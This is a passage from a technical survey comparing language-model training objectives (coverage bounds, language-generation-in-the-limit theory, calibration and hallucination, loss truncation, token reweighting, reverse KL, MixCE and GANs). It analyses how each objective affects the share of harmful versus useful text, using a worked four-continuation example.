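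Chen and colleagues designed the task to bring out this effect, and the model lost coverage during fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how often large pretraining runs lose coverage. It does show that maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee coverage when the model cannot fit the data. They propose choosing among saved checkpoints with a tournament. For each checkpoint, they count how often each rival gives a piece of held-out text at least N times the probability that the checkpoint gives it, and they keep the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this method picked better starting points for repeated sampling than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest KL did.

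### Coverage of harmful text

Like the divergences, the coverage profile ignores whether responses are good or harmful. Suppose that harmful replies make up a share h of the data, and let T be the distribution of those replies alone. A chain rule in the same paper then gives

Cov_N(T‖Q) ≤ (1/h) × Cov_hN(P‖Q)

Chen and colleagues use the rule to show that a model inherits correct answers from its data, but the same rule applies equally to threats. If a model has a forward KL of 0.1 and threats have a share of 0.25, the bound for threats at N = 4,000 is 4 × 0.1/5.91, or 0.07. A user who can recognise the kind of threat they want and draws about 37,000 samples will therefore do nearly as well as someone choosing from the threats in the data. For good advice, with a share of 0.10, the bound at the same N is 0.20.

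So the guarantee is stronger for the threats than for the advice, only because the threats are more common. For any kind of text that makes up 1% of the data, the bound at this N exceeds 1 and is useless. Low forward KL therefore preserves common harms along with the common skills a developer wants to keep for post-training.

### Breadth against validity

One line of theory studies, without using probabilities, whether a generator could cover everything acceptable and nothing else. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) define a language as an infinite set of strings and set up a game in which an adversary picks one from a possibly infinite list of candidates. The adversary shows the language's strings one at a time, eventually including every one. After each, the algorithm has to produce a new string, without being told whether it is valid. The algorithm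 succeeds if, from some point on, all the strings it produces belong to the language.

E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can always identify the language the adversary picked. Generating from that language is easier, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an algorithm that succeeds for every countable list of candidates. The algorithm keeps the candidates that fit all the strings seen so far and generates from one that is contained in every fitting candidate listed before it. After some finite time, the candidate it chooses is always either the true language or a subset of it.

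The part of the language that the algorithm generates can be tiny. Suppose the true language is all the positive whole numbers, and it comes first on the list of candidates. Each later candidate contains the numbers from 1 to n and all powers of two, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the adversary shows the numbers in order, each one twice, the algorithm always finds a narrow candidate that fits, and it generates only powers of two forever. Its outputs are all correct, but they leave out almost all of the language. This failure is usually called mode collapse.

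*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that, for many collections of languages, no generator can avoid invalid strings without sacrificing breadth. Under the paper's strict definition, a generator has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen string of the language approaches 1 as the training sample grows.

That result depends largely on the word "every". Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, instead measure the fraction of the true language that an algorithm eventually produces, and find that an algorithm can always generate validly while keeping this fraction above zero. Their first guarantee was one eighth, according to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026). *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that one half is achievable and is the best possible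 constant, but that validity can also force a local form of mode collapse, in which the algorithm produces almost nothing from some stretches of the language.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of languages, allowing a higher rate of invalid strings does not increase breadth. But errors can help when strings must appear by a deadline. In that setting, *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) shows that timely breadth is impossible without errors and possible with sparse ones.

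These theorems apply only loosely to language models. They guarantee that output will eventually be valid, but this may take more examples than any corpus contains. Their measure of coverage also counts strings without regard to their value, so an algorithm that covers half of a language could omit all of its good advice.

### Why calibrated models make errors

When probabilities are considered again, the tension becomes the minimum error rate for calibrated models mentioned earlier. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this minimum for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of new birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the corpus never gave. A calibrated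 model puts about that much probability on birthday statements about these people. It cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive this from a more general result about classification. Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors. The test set for the classifier is half valid text from the data and half errors picked uniformly from E. The language model itself serves as the classifier, by accepting any response to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then

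error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all accepted responses and the probability that the data give them.

The proof adds the model's probability on errors the classifier accepts to its probability on errors the classifier rejects. If the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction a of the errors, the model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so their total probability is at least a. If the classifier wrongly rejects a fraction b of the valid data, a calibrated model puts a probability of about b on rejected responses. Valid responses can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, and the rest must be errors. The error rate is therefore at least a + b, which is twice the misclassification rate, minus |V|/|E| and any calibration error.

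Log loss keeps δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the accepted responses, scaling those probabilities up or down together would lower the loss, so training would correct the error. In the birthday example, with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 18%.

The bound assumes error-free data, one way to state each fact, and test questions drawn from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the first two assumptions fail. They argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to the popular conclusion, because a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound does not rule out such a program because its δ is large. Post-training can also increase a model's δ. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of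 GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

A model that stops guessing loses coverage. Its guesses are a fault if nothing checks them, but useful if something does. For example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is almost always wrong with one sample, but with a thousand samples and a reliable checker it finds the right date 94% of the time. If it always said "I don't know" instead, it would never find the date.

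The bound is informative when errors vastly outnumber valid responses, as wrong dates outnumber right ones. Harmless texts are not a small minority of plausible texts, so if harmful texts were counted as the errors, the term |V|/|E| would cancel most or all of the bound. The bound therefore does not give a useful minimum rate of harmful output for a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

### Generating while avoiding a harmful set

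*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) explicitly adds harm to the game. The adversary picks a true language K and a harmful language H, which may overlap, and shows labelled strings from both. The algorithm must produce new strings that are in K but not in H, or a special symbol if only finitely many such strings exist.

They prove that this is at least as hard as identifying a language, which Gold's theorem shows is impossible in general. A safe generator could test whether one language lies inside another by treating the first as K and the second as H, then checking whether it generates any strings. An algorithm with this test could sort the candidates that fit the examples from smallest to largest and always guess the smallest, which would eventually be the true language.

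The difficulty comes from cases where there may be nothing safe left to write, and a language model is hardly in that situation. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that safe generation is possible if every possible K contains infinitely many strings outside every possible H. Their algorithm assumes the smallest true language and the largest harmful one that fit the examples, and writes only strings that are in the first but not the second. This applies the original game's narrow strategy twice, so it may sacrifice much breadth. It also relies on the adversary eventually labelling every harmful string, which is far more help than any real classifier gives. Without the guarantee of infinite differences, a broad enough candidate for H can contain all of the assumed K, leaving the algorithm nothing to write even when harmless strings exist.

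## Loss truncation: skipping the text a model finds hardest

Loss truncation trains a model with log loss but skips the examples on which the loss is highest. This deliberately gives up some coverage, because the model no longer has to assign probability to those examples. Kang and Hashimoto proposed the method in 2020 to stop models from inventing facts in news headlines. As a safety measure, it helps only where harmful text is hard to predict. Its advantages are that it removes the infinite penalty for omissions and needs no labels of what is harmful.

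### Dropping the highest losses

The headline problem started in the training data. Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 headlines by hand from Gigaword, a collection of news text paired with headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the accompanying text, such as the day something happened. A model can't work out such a fact from the article, so it can only learn to guess. In this dataset, a high loss was a fairly good sign of a bad example. The average log loss was 34.3 on headlines with unsupported facts and 20.5 on the others, and more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained unsupported facts.

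Training begins with a "hot start", which is ordinary maximum likelihood on all the data. Early in training every loss is high, so truncation would remove good and bad examples alike. The model can also learn grammar from a headline that contains an invented fact. After the hot start, the program uses a histogram of the losses on the last 10,000 examples to estimate the threshold that separates the highest fraction c from the rest. It sets the loss to zero for every example above the threshold, so those examples no longer affect the parameters. In the experiment on headlines, the hot start and the truncated phase each lasted 100,000 updates.

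Kang and Hashimoto prove that this kind of training limits the total variation distance between data and model. Let P_t be the data distribution after removal of a fraction c. Then

TV(P, Q)² ≤ ½ KL(P_t‖Q) + 2c + c²

The proof adds two distances. Removing a fraction c moves the data distribution by a total variation distance of at most c. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance from the truncated data to the model is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. Together these give

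TV(P, Q) ≤ √(½ KL(P_t‖Q)) + c

and squaring both sides, with some rounding up, gives the published bound. For the earlier example of a model that cannot produce 2% of the data, the published bound limits the total variation distance to about 0.20, and the unsquared version gives 0.02, which is the true value.

Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the published bound is uninformative once 2c + c² reaches 1. That happens at c = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, even if the model fits the truncated data perfectly. The headline-generation experiment used c = 0.6, which makes the bound at least 1.56. The unsquared version still limits the distance to 0.6 plus the fitting error, but at a distance of 0.6 the best possible judge would identify the source of a headline 80% of the time.

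The theorem also holds whichever examples the program removes, so a program that dropped only sound advice would have a guarantee of the same form. Dropping the highest-loss examples is a heuristic for making the KL term small.

### The headline experiment

Kang and Hashimoto measured distinguishability with a score called HUSE. It is twice the error rate of a classifier that uses crowd workers' ratings and the model's log probabilities to tell human headlines from generated ones. A score of 1 means the classifier can do no better than chance. Two further scores isolate quality and diversity. The last column below adds a rejection step, which draws many headlines from the truncated model and returns one at random from the most probable tenth.

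| Score | Ordinary model | Truncated model | Truncated, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUSE | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Quality | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Diversity | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Truncation alone clearly improved quality but moderately reduced diversity, and the overall improvement was small. Some loss of diversity was inevitable at c = 0.6. If 35% of all headlines contain unsupported facts, dropping 60% of the data must remove at least 38% of the sound headlines.

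In the best-known result, crowd workers rated headlines for factual accuracy, meaning how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. The truncated model with rejection scored 3.79, human headlines 3.63, and the ordinary model 3.51 with beam search (which looks for a highly probable output) and 2.96 with plain sampling. A model can beat the human headlines because a third of the human headlines contain unsupported facts. It's hard to say how much of the improvement is due to truncation, because the workers rated neither the truncated model without rejection nor the ordinary model with it, and rejection had removed most of the diversity.

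### Weighting single tokens

Dropping a whole example is crude, since most of its words may be fine. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, put a weight on each token instead. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, their method, TaiLr, multiplies that token's log loss by

weight = p / (γ + (1 − γ)p)

With γ at 0, every weight is 1 and the method is maximum likelihood. With γ at 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.91 and a token with probability 0.01 gets 0.09. Under maximum likelihood, a token's influence on the model grows as 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives it. The least likely tokens therefore have the most influence, and the weight cancels most of it.

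TaiLr is motivated by total variation distance, but its optimum is not the data distribution. Its updates are the ones that log loss would produce if γ + (1 − γ)p replaced p. This quantity never falls below γ, so the loss on anything the model leaves out is at most ln(1/γ), or 2.3 nats when γ is 0.1. In the four-continuation example, if we treat each continuation as a single token and ignore a minimum weight that Ji and colleagues set for early training, the optimum for γ = 0.1 is 73% harmless small talk, 24% threats, 3% good advice and no garbage. The share of threats barely changes, while good advice loses about 70% of its share.

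Ji and colleagues compared the methods on several tasks. On German-to-English translation, loss truncation scored slightly above maximum likelihood (34.5 against 34.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation), and TaiLr scored 35.1. On open-ended stories, loss truncation scored well below maximum likelihood (45.4 against 56.4 on Mauve, a measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing), and TaiLr scored 64.6. A story's loss is the sum of its token losses, so long stories tend to have higher losses. Truncation had therefore dropped them, and the model wrote stories that were too short. Pretraining on blocks of equal length would mostly avoid this problem.

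The best γ also differed greatly between tasks, from about 0.1 for translation to about 0.00001 for stories. At the smaller value, a token's weight falls below one half only if its probability is under about one in 100,000, so the method has little effect on nearly all tokens. Stories have many acceptable continuations at each point, so a good word often has a low probability. Most pretraining text resembles stories more than translations in this respect, so aggressive down-weighting is probably unsuitable for pretraining.

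*Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three reasons a token may have a low probability: many continuations were acceptable, the model has not learned enough yet, or the text contains an error. The method drops a low-probability token only if the model was confident in a different one. It computes the Euclidean distance between the predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others. Suppose the token in the text had probability 0.01. If the remaining 0.99 was spread evenly over thousands of other tokens, the distance is about 0.99. If it was all on one other token, the distance is 1.40, and the method drops the token in the text.

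Ordinary loss truncation has a mixed record even against outright errors. When Li, Xu and colleagues added untranslated sentences to translation data, truncation scored below maximum likelihood at 10% noise (33.2 versus 34.9 BLEU) and above it at 50% (29.4 versus 28.6), where their own method reached 32.4. *Don't Take It Literally* (2021) reports nearly the opposite pattern, with small gains on clean or mildly noisy data and poor results under heavy noise.

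### Surprising text and harmful text

None of these methods uses information about harm. In the four-continuation example, a model that fits the data has a loss of 0.51 on harmless small talk, 1.39 on threats, 2.30 on good advice and 3.00 on garbage. Dropping the hardest 15% of the data therefore removes exactly the good advice and the garbage, which raises the share of threats from 25% to 29%.

Raising c doesn't help until it reaches 0.40, which removes the threats but also everything else except small talk. Lowering c to 0.05 removes only the garbage and leaves the threats at 26%. Truncation would work better on a corpus where the threats were rarer than the advice or more oddly written. The method's value for safety therefore depends on whether harmful text is surprising to the model, which researchers have measured on web data.

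They usually measure surprise by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, examined 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much pretraining data. They scored each page with the kind of language model that data filters use, trained on high-quality text such as Wikipedia, and divided the pages into three equal groups by perplexity. They then searched for sexual and hateful content with word lists and two hate speech classifiers, HateSonar and DELIMIT. The table gives the percentage of pages that each method flagged. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the percentage that would remain if the most surprising third were removed.

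| Method | Least surprising third | Most surprising third | All pages | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more sexual terms | 0.42 | 3.11 | 1.36 | 0.5 |
| Three or more hate terms | 6.19 | 8.26 | 6.38 | 5.4 |
| HateSonar | 3.47 | 5.09 | 4.02 | 3.5 |
| DELIMIT | 5.77 | 5.66 | 5.24 | 5.0 |

Removing a third of web pages by perplexity would cut the rate of sexual pages by almost two thirds but hardly change the rate of hate speech. DELIMIT found slightly more hate speech in the least surprising pages than in the most surprising ones. Perplexity correlated only weakly with the results of every detection method. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the detectors were unreliable and each found clear cases that the others missed. Still, perplexity separated hate speech poorly under three quite different methods.

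This test probably favored truncation, because a scoring model trained on encyclopedic prose assigns low probability to crude forum talk. Loss truncation uses the loss of the model in training, which has been trained on a great deal of forum talk and predicts it more easily. Truncation would therefore tend to drop specialist writing or text in a minority dialect instead.

Perplexity is a much better indicator of harm when the scoring model was trained on harmful text. *Perplexed by Quality* (Jansen, Tong and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple word-sequence model trained only on web pages labelled as adult content, which was used to flag any page with a *low* perplexity. On test data the method scored 99% on macro F1, a measure that balances missed pages and false alarms and counts both classes equally. This score may be too high, because the harmful test pages came from a web crawl and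 the harmless ones from curated sources. A standard classifier trained for the same paper on similarly mixed sources scored 91% on its own test but flagged 65% of ordinary web text as harmful.

The perplexity method flagged a more plausible 1% of web text. But on a file from outside the part of the crawl that supplied its training pages, it caught only 4 of the 31 pages that already had an adult label. Jansen and colleagues suggest that those pages contained kinds of adult content absent from the model's training pages. The method differs from truncation because it relies on someone's judgment of which training pages are harmful, while truncation uses only the loss.

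### Comparing two losses

A second model can also help to separate useful difficulty from useless difficulty. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, first train a reference model on a small, carefully chosen corpus. They then score every token in the large corpus by its excess loss:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

The model trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss, which were the top 60% in the experiments with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and the top 70% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The other tokens still serve as context. Suppose a common word has a loss of 0.1 under both models, a step in a proof has a loss of 3 under the model in training and 1 under the reference model, and a random code has a loss of 9 under both. Rho-1 trains on the proof step and skips the other two. Loss truncation would drop the random code first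 and the proof step next, and keep the common word, from which the model has almost nothing left to learn.

The four-continuation example shows how this selection would treat harm if the reference corpus were 80% small talk, 18% good advice, 1% threats and 1% garbage. For a model that fits the original data, the excess loss is 0.59 on advice, 0.29 on small talk, −1.61 on garbage and −3.22 on threats. Training on the top 70% would at first use only the advice and the small talk. If the model's share of threats then fell below the reference level, their excess loss would rise and training would select some of them again. The model would settle at about 84% small talk, 14% advice, 1% threats and 1% garbage. The selection therefore pulls the model towards the reference corpus and can make it only as safe as that corpus.

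Lin and colleagues tested how the method affects capability by continuing the pretraining of existing models. After training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, the smaller model averaged 38.1% accuracy on mathematics tests with selection and 21.6% without it, while the larger model averaged 66.2% with selection and 55.8% without. After training on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, the smaller model gained an average of 6.8 points across 15 benchmarks.

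Part of the gain on mathematics came from the reference corpus, which included half a billion tokens of well-chosen and synthetic mathematics. When the reference model was trained only on the same web text as the main model, selecting tokens raised average accuracy by at most 3.3 points. This smaller gain is a better guide to what skipping tokens achieves without outside information.

Lin and colleagues also tracked token losses through ordinary training. Loss stayed low for about 51% of tokens, fell markedly for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. Many of the tokens whose losses kept fluctuating were noisy. A truncation rule with c at 0.11 might therefore catch a good deal of noise late in training, but it cannot separate these tokens from the 26% that are hard at first and learnable later.

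### Random noise in pretraining data

The case for truncation rests on the assumption that outliers spoil the model's fit to everything else, as the small cluster did to the single bell curve. Large language models seem much less sensitive to outliers. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) pretrained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on web text with added sequences of random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by only about 0.2% when 5% of the data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was noise.

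A flexible model can use context to learn the noise separately, whereas the single bell curve had no context and had to compromise between the noise and the clean data. After a few random tokens, the context makes it clear that more are coming, so the model can predict gibberish there and ordinary English everywhere else. Ru and colleagues assume that clean and noisy text never share a context, and prove that below a certain share of noise, the best model for the mixture is also the best model for clean text.

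Ru and colleagues also found that noise drawn from nearly the whole vocabulary barely changed accuracy on classification tasks. With a simple linear classifier on top of the model, average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. But a small change in loss doesn't guarantee a small change in usefulness. When they drew token numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about a hundredth of the vocabulary, accuracy fell to 69.8%, even though this narrower noise raised the loss on clean text by less than the same amount of broad noise did.

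Noise can also make a training run diverge. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens into documents and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, repeating each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous best for at least 600 steps. No run on clean data diverged. Divergence became more likely with more noise and with larger models, especially deeper ones. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when 5% of the tokens were noise.

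The most destabilising noise came from a very small vocabulary, such as five tokens repeated in random order. Loss truncation is poorly suited to finding this noise. At 5% noise, a model that has learned the pattern has a loss of about 4.6 nats on an inserted token from a set of five, compared with about 15.2 on one from the full vocabulary of 200,000. Noise from the full vocabulary is therefore much easier to detect, although it is less harmful. A hot start would also expose the model to all the noise early in training, and some runs diverged as early as step 1,000.

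### Truncation in pretraining

No published full-scale pretraining run appears to use loss truncation, and no published test appears to measure whether it makes a base model write less harmful text. In the nearest experiment, which was small, Li, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large from scratch with five passes over a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity on held-out articles was 25.9 with maximum likelihood, 25.6 with TaiLr, 24.6 with loss truncation and 24.3 with the best version of their own method. Wikipedia is far more uniform than a web corpus, so this result is weak evidence about how much truncation would reduce coverage.

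Some larger experiments use related ideas. *When Less is More* (2023) scored pretraining data by perplexity and other measures before training, and improved test perplexity by 1% with half the data. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) resembles a hot start followed by gentle truncation. It gives extra weight early in training to examples with a large effect on the model, then reduces their weight later, when a large effect is more likely to indicate noise.

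*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) applies a soft rule to whole domains, weighting each in inverse proportion to the square root of its loss. A domain with twice the loss of another gets 71% as much weight. In a run on 30 billion tokens of general knowledge and mathematics, this scored 0.8 points higher than equal weights on a broad knowledge test and 12.1 points higher on school mathematics. A fixed 1:2 weighting did about as well, so the gain probably came from a better balance between the two domains rather than from removing bad text.

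Other researchers have had success with the opposite rule. *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports faster convergence and better performance in experiments that included models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Its method gives larger weights to examples with a higher loss, according to *DataFlex* (2026). In the four-continuation example, such a rule would favour not only the good advice but also the threats and the garbage over the small talk.

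## Reverse KL and adversarial objectives: judging the text the model writes

Unlike maximum likelihood and loss truncation, which score text that people wrote, reverse KL and adversarial training score text that the model wrote. They can therefore directly penalise gibberish and other output that no person would produce, but not threats that read as if a person wrote them. Both also tend to narrow the range of text a model writes, which removes continuations that are rare after a given prefix, whether harmful or valuable.

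### What reverse KL needs

Computing reverse KL during pretraining would require drawing texts from the model and then finding P(x), the probability of each text under the data distribution. Drawing the texts is possible but slow, because a transformer generates a document one token at a time, whereas it can compute its loss at every position of a corpus document in one parallel pass.

The main obstacle is that nobody knows P(x). *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) treats pretraining as a form of distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher. The teacher here is whatever process produced the text of the web, and it supplies samples but no probabilities. Samples are enough for forward KL, but reverse KL uses log P(x) to score each text the model writes.

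A developer could train a second model by maximum likelihood and use its probabilities in place of P. But the second model would have the same faults the new objective is meant to avoid, including the smoothing that gives implausible text too much probability.

### Collapse onto the likeliest text

Reverse KL is the sum of two terms that pull in opposite directions:

KL(Q‖P) = −Σ Q(x) log P(x) + Σ Q(x) log Q(x)

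The first term, the reverse cross-entropy, measures how improbable the model's text is under the data. The second is the negative of the model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. A model can minimise the first term by always writing the most likely text. In the four-continuation example, the reverse cross-entropy is 1.03 for a model that matches the data and 0.51 for one that only makes small talk. Subtracting the entropy reverses this ranking. The matching model has an entropy of 1.03, so its reverse KL is zero. The small-talk model has an entropy of zero, so its reverse KL stays at 0.51.

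Weakening the entropy term produces a partial collapse. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, put a weight λ on the reverse cross-entropy and 1 − λ on the negative entropy. They prove that the best solution is then

Q(x) ∝ P(x)^α, where α = λ/(1 − λ)

Equal weights give α = 1, which reproduces the data distribution. A larger λ raises every probability to a higher power, which favours whatever was already common. The table applies the formula to the running example.

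| Weight λ | Small talk | Threats | Good advice | Garbage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (reverse KL) | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.67 | 83% | 14% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 97% | 2.9% | 0.07% | 0.005% |
| 1 (no entropy term) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Threats become rarer, but good advice disappears much faster. At λ = 0.8, threats keep more than a tenth of their original share, while advice keeps less than a hundredth. Small talk dominates only because it is the most common reply after this prefix. If another prefix came from a forum devoted to harassment, where threats made up 60% of replies and small talk 25%, the same λ would make the model write threats 97% of the time.

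The model could still make threats less often on average. If one prefix in ten is hostile and the rest are like the original, threats make up 28.5% of replies in the data and 12.3% after training with λ = 0.8. But the model has become worse when a user chooses the prefix, because a hostile prefix now produces a threat almost every time.

A developer can get this kind of concentration without a new training objective by lowering the sampling temperature, which divides the model's scores before the softmax. A temperature of 0.25 has the same effect on single tokens as α = 4. Unlike a change made in training, a temperature setting is easy to undo.

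Researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Collapse occurs when the model can't fit the data, as with the single bell curve, or when a method drops the entropy term or estimates the objective badly.

### MixCE

Zhang and colleagues designed MixCE to get some of the precision of reverse KL without the collapse. It mixes the forward and reverse cross-entropies and minimises

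−η Σ P(x) log Q(x) − (1 − η) Σ Q(x) log P(x)

At η = 1 this is maximum likelihood. The method leaves out the entropy term of reverse KL because the forward cross-entropy already pushes the model to spread out. The second sum still contains log P(x), so Zhang and colleagues approximate its gradient in four steps:

1. They replace log P(x) with P(x). The quantity to increase is now Σ Q(x)P(x), which is the chance that a text from the model and a text from the data are identical.
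2. The gradient of Q(x) is Q(x) times the gradient of log Q(x), so the gradient of the whole sum is Σ P(x)Q(x)∇log Q(x).
3. This sum is also an average of Q(x)∇log Q(x) over the data. A program can estimate it by drawing documents from the corpus, without knowing P(x).
4. For a long text, Q(x) is too small for a computer to represent. They therefore replace it with the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

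The result is ordinary maximum likelihood training in which each corpus token has the weight

η + (1 − η)Q(token | context)

When η is 0.1, a token to which the model assigns probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.55, and one with probability 0.01 has a weight of 0.11. Training takes no more compute than maximum likelihood.

These approximations remove most of what made reverse KL different. The model no longer writes anything during training. The first step also removes the severe penalty for implausible text, because log P(x) falls without limit as a text becomes less plausible, while P(x) is close to zero for both rare and impossible text. The resulting rule strengthens tokens the model already expects. At η = 0 it is identical to TaiLr, the token-weighting method described earlier, with γ = 1.

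If we treat each continuation in the running example as a single token, the best solution under this rule at η = 0.5 is 69% small talk, 20% threats, 7% good advice and 4% garbage. At η = 0.1, the shares are 91%, 7%, 2% and 1%. Advice again loses a larger fraction of its share than threats do.

Zhang and colleagues first tested MixCE where they knew P exactly. They built "human" languages in which each word depends only on the one before it, made some transitions impossible, and trained small networks on 50,000 sequences. The table shows the results for a 1,000-word language whose transitions came from counts in web text. The Jensen–Shannon column shows the average divergence between the true and learned probabilities, and the last column shows the average learned probability of an impossible transition.

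| Objective | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Impossible transitions, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (maximum likelihood) | 0.081 | 150 |
| Reverse KL | 0.330 | 6 |
| Mixture of the two KLs | 0.075 | 117 |
| Exact MixCE, using P | 0.074 | 114 |
| Approximate MixCE | 0.079 | 142 |

Reverse KL almost eliminated impossible transitions, but the language it learned was four times as far from the true one as the language learned with maximum likelihood. A mixture of forward and reverse KL was slightly better than maximum likelihood on both measures. The approximation needed for real text, where the true distribution P is unknown, kept only about a quarter of that gain.

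The MixCE paper fine-tuned GPT-2 models of three sizes on Wikipedia articles, web pages and stories. It scored them with Mauve, which measures how similar generated text is to human text. Compared with maximum likelihood, MixCE raised the largest model's score under plain sampling from 0.75 to 0.95 on Wikipedia, from 0.81 to 0.94 on web pages and from 0.87 to 0.94 on stories. Perplexity usually got worse, rising from 18.2 to 23.4 on Wikipedia. Human judges preferred MixCE's text on Wikipedia by 135 votes to 85 and on web pages by 139 to 79, but on stories they slightly preferred the text from maximum likelihood, by 119 to 111.

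Much of this advantage disappeared once both kinds of model used nucleus sampling with a tuned threshold. On Wikipedia, the largest models then scored 0.96 and 0.97. The best threshold was 0.99 for MixCE but as low as 0.85 for maximum likelihood, so MixCE had mainly removed the same improbable tokens that a sampling rule can remove later. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding a line break to the end of each text could bring the Mauve score below 0.01, so these scores need some caution. When they compared fragments of equal length instead, nearly all models scored at least 0.90 and the differences shrank, though MixCE usually stayed ahead.

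The MixCE paper suggests pretraining as a future use but doesn't recommend it yet, because the best η changed with the dataset and model size, and searching for it would require several pretraining runs. At η = 0 the text degenerated. The paper also says it is unknown whether MixCE makes a model more factual or less biased.

### Searching for the nearest example

Another way to avoid needing the unknown P(x) is to measure how close a generated sample is to real ones. Gladstone, Ji and Du (2026), in *Explorative Modeling*, propose two forms of this, mostly for images and video. In the reverse form, the model generates one sample and is trained towards the closest of K training examples. A sample far from all K has a high loss, so distance replaces −log P(x).

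Gladstone and colleagues show that, in a smoothed version with large K, this loss equals the reverse KL plus the model's entropy. That sum is the reverse cross-entropy, so the model can reduce its loss by generating less varied text. They suggest adding an entropy bonus to prevent collapse, or combining the reverse form with the forward one.

In the forward form, the model generates K candidates for each training example and trains only the closest one. Every example trains some candidate, so the model can't ignore part of the data. Gladstone and colleagues show that this is maximum likelihood for a mixture of the K candidates. It keeps the same divergence and helps by making the model more flexible, so it is a remedy for misspecification.

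The main experiments used the forward form. When applied to a strong image-generation method, it matched the original method's final performance with 6.2 times fewer training samples and 4.1 times less computation. It also improved masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Using eight candidates gave a better trade-off between perplexity and entropy at every setting tested.

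Ordinary language models were the hardest case. The search needs a random input to select among candidates, and a next-token predictor has no natural place for one. A softmax can also already represent many alternative next tokens, so there is less to gain. Gladstone and colleagues report only modest early improvements in data efficiency. Neither form assesses harm, since the nearest example to a generated threat may well be a human-written threat.

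### The adversarial objective

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns its judge from samples. The generator writes text, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(x) that a text x came from the data. The discriminator tries to maximise

E_P[log D(x)] + E_Q[log(1 − D(x))]

where E_P is an average over the data and E_Q an average over the generator's text. The generator tries to minimise the same quantity. For a fixed generator, the ideal discriminator is

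D(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

With this discriminator, the objective equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus 2 ln 2, so the generator does best when it matches the data.

An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. Text has no equivalent because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Language GANs therefore usually use policy gradients, a reinforcement learning technique that raises the probability of each sampled token in proportion to a reward, here the discriminator's score. These gradient estimates are noisy because one score for a whole text gives little information about which words were responsible. SeqGAN, a 2017 method, reduced the noise by completing each partial sentence several times and averaging the scores.

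A perfect discriminator would undo the safety improvement in the running example. Threats make up 5% of the hand-altered model's replies but 25% of the data, so D is 0.83 for threats. It is 0.43 for small talk, which the model writes too often, and 0.50 for good advice and garbage. Threats earn the highest reward because the model writes them too rarely. Once the model writes them as often as people do, every reply scores 0.50.

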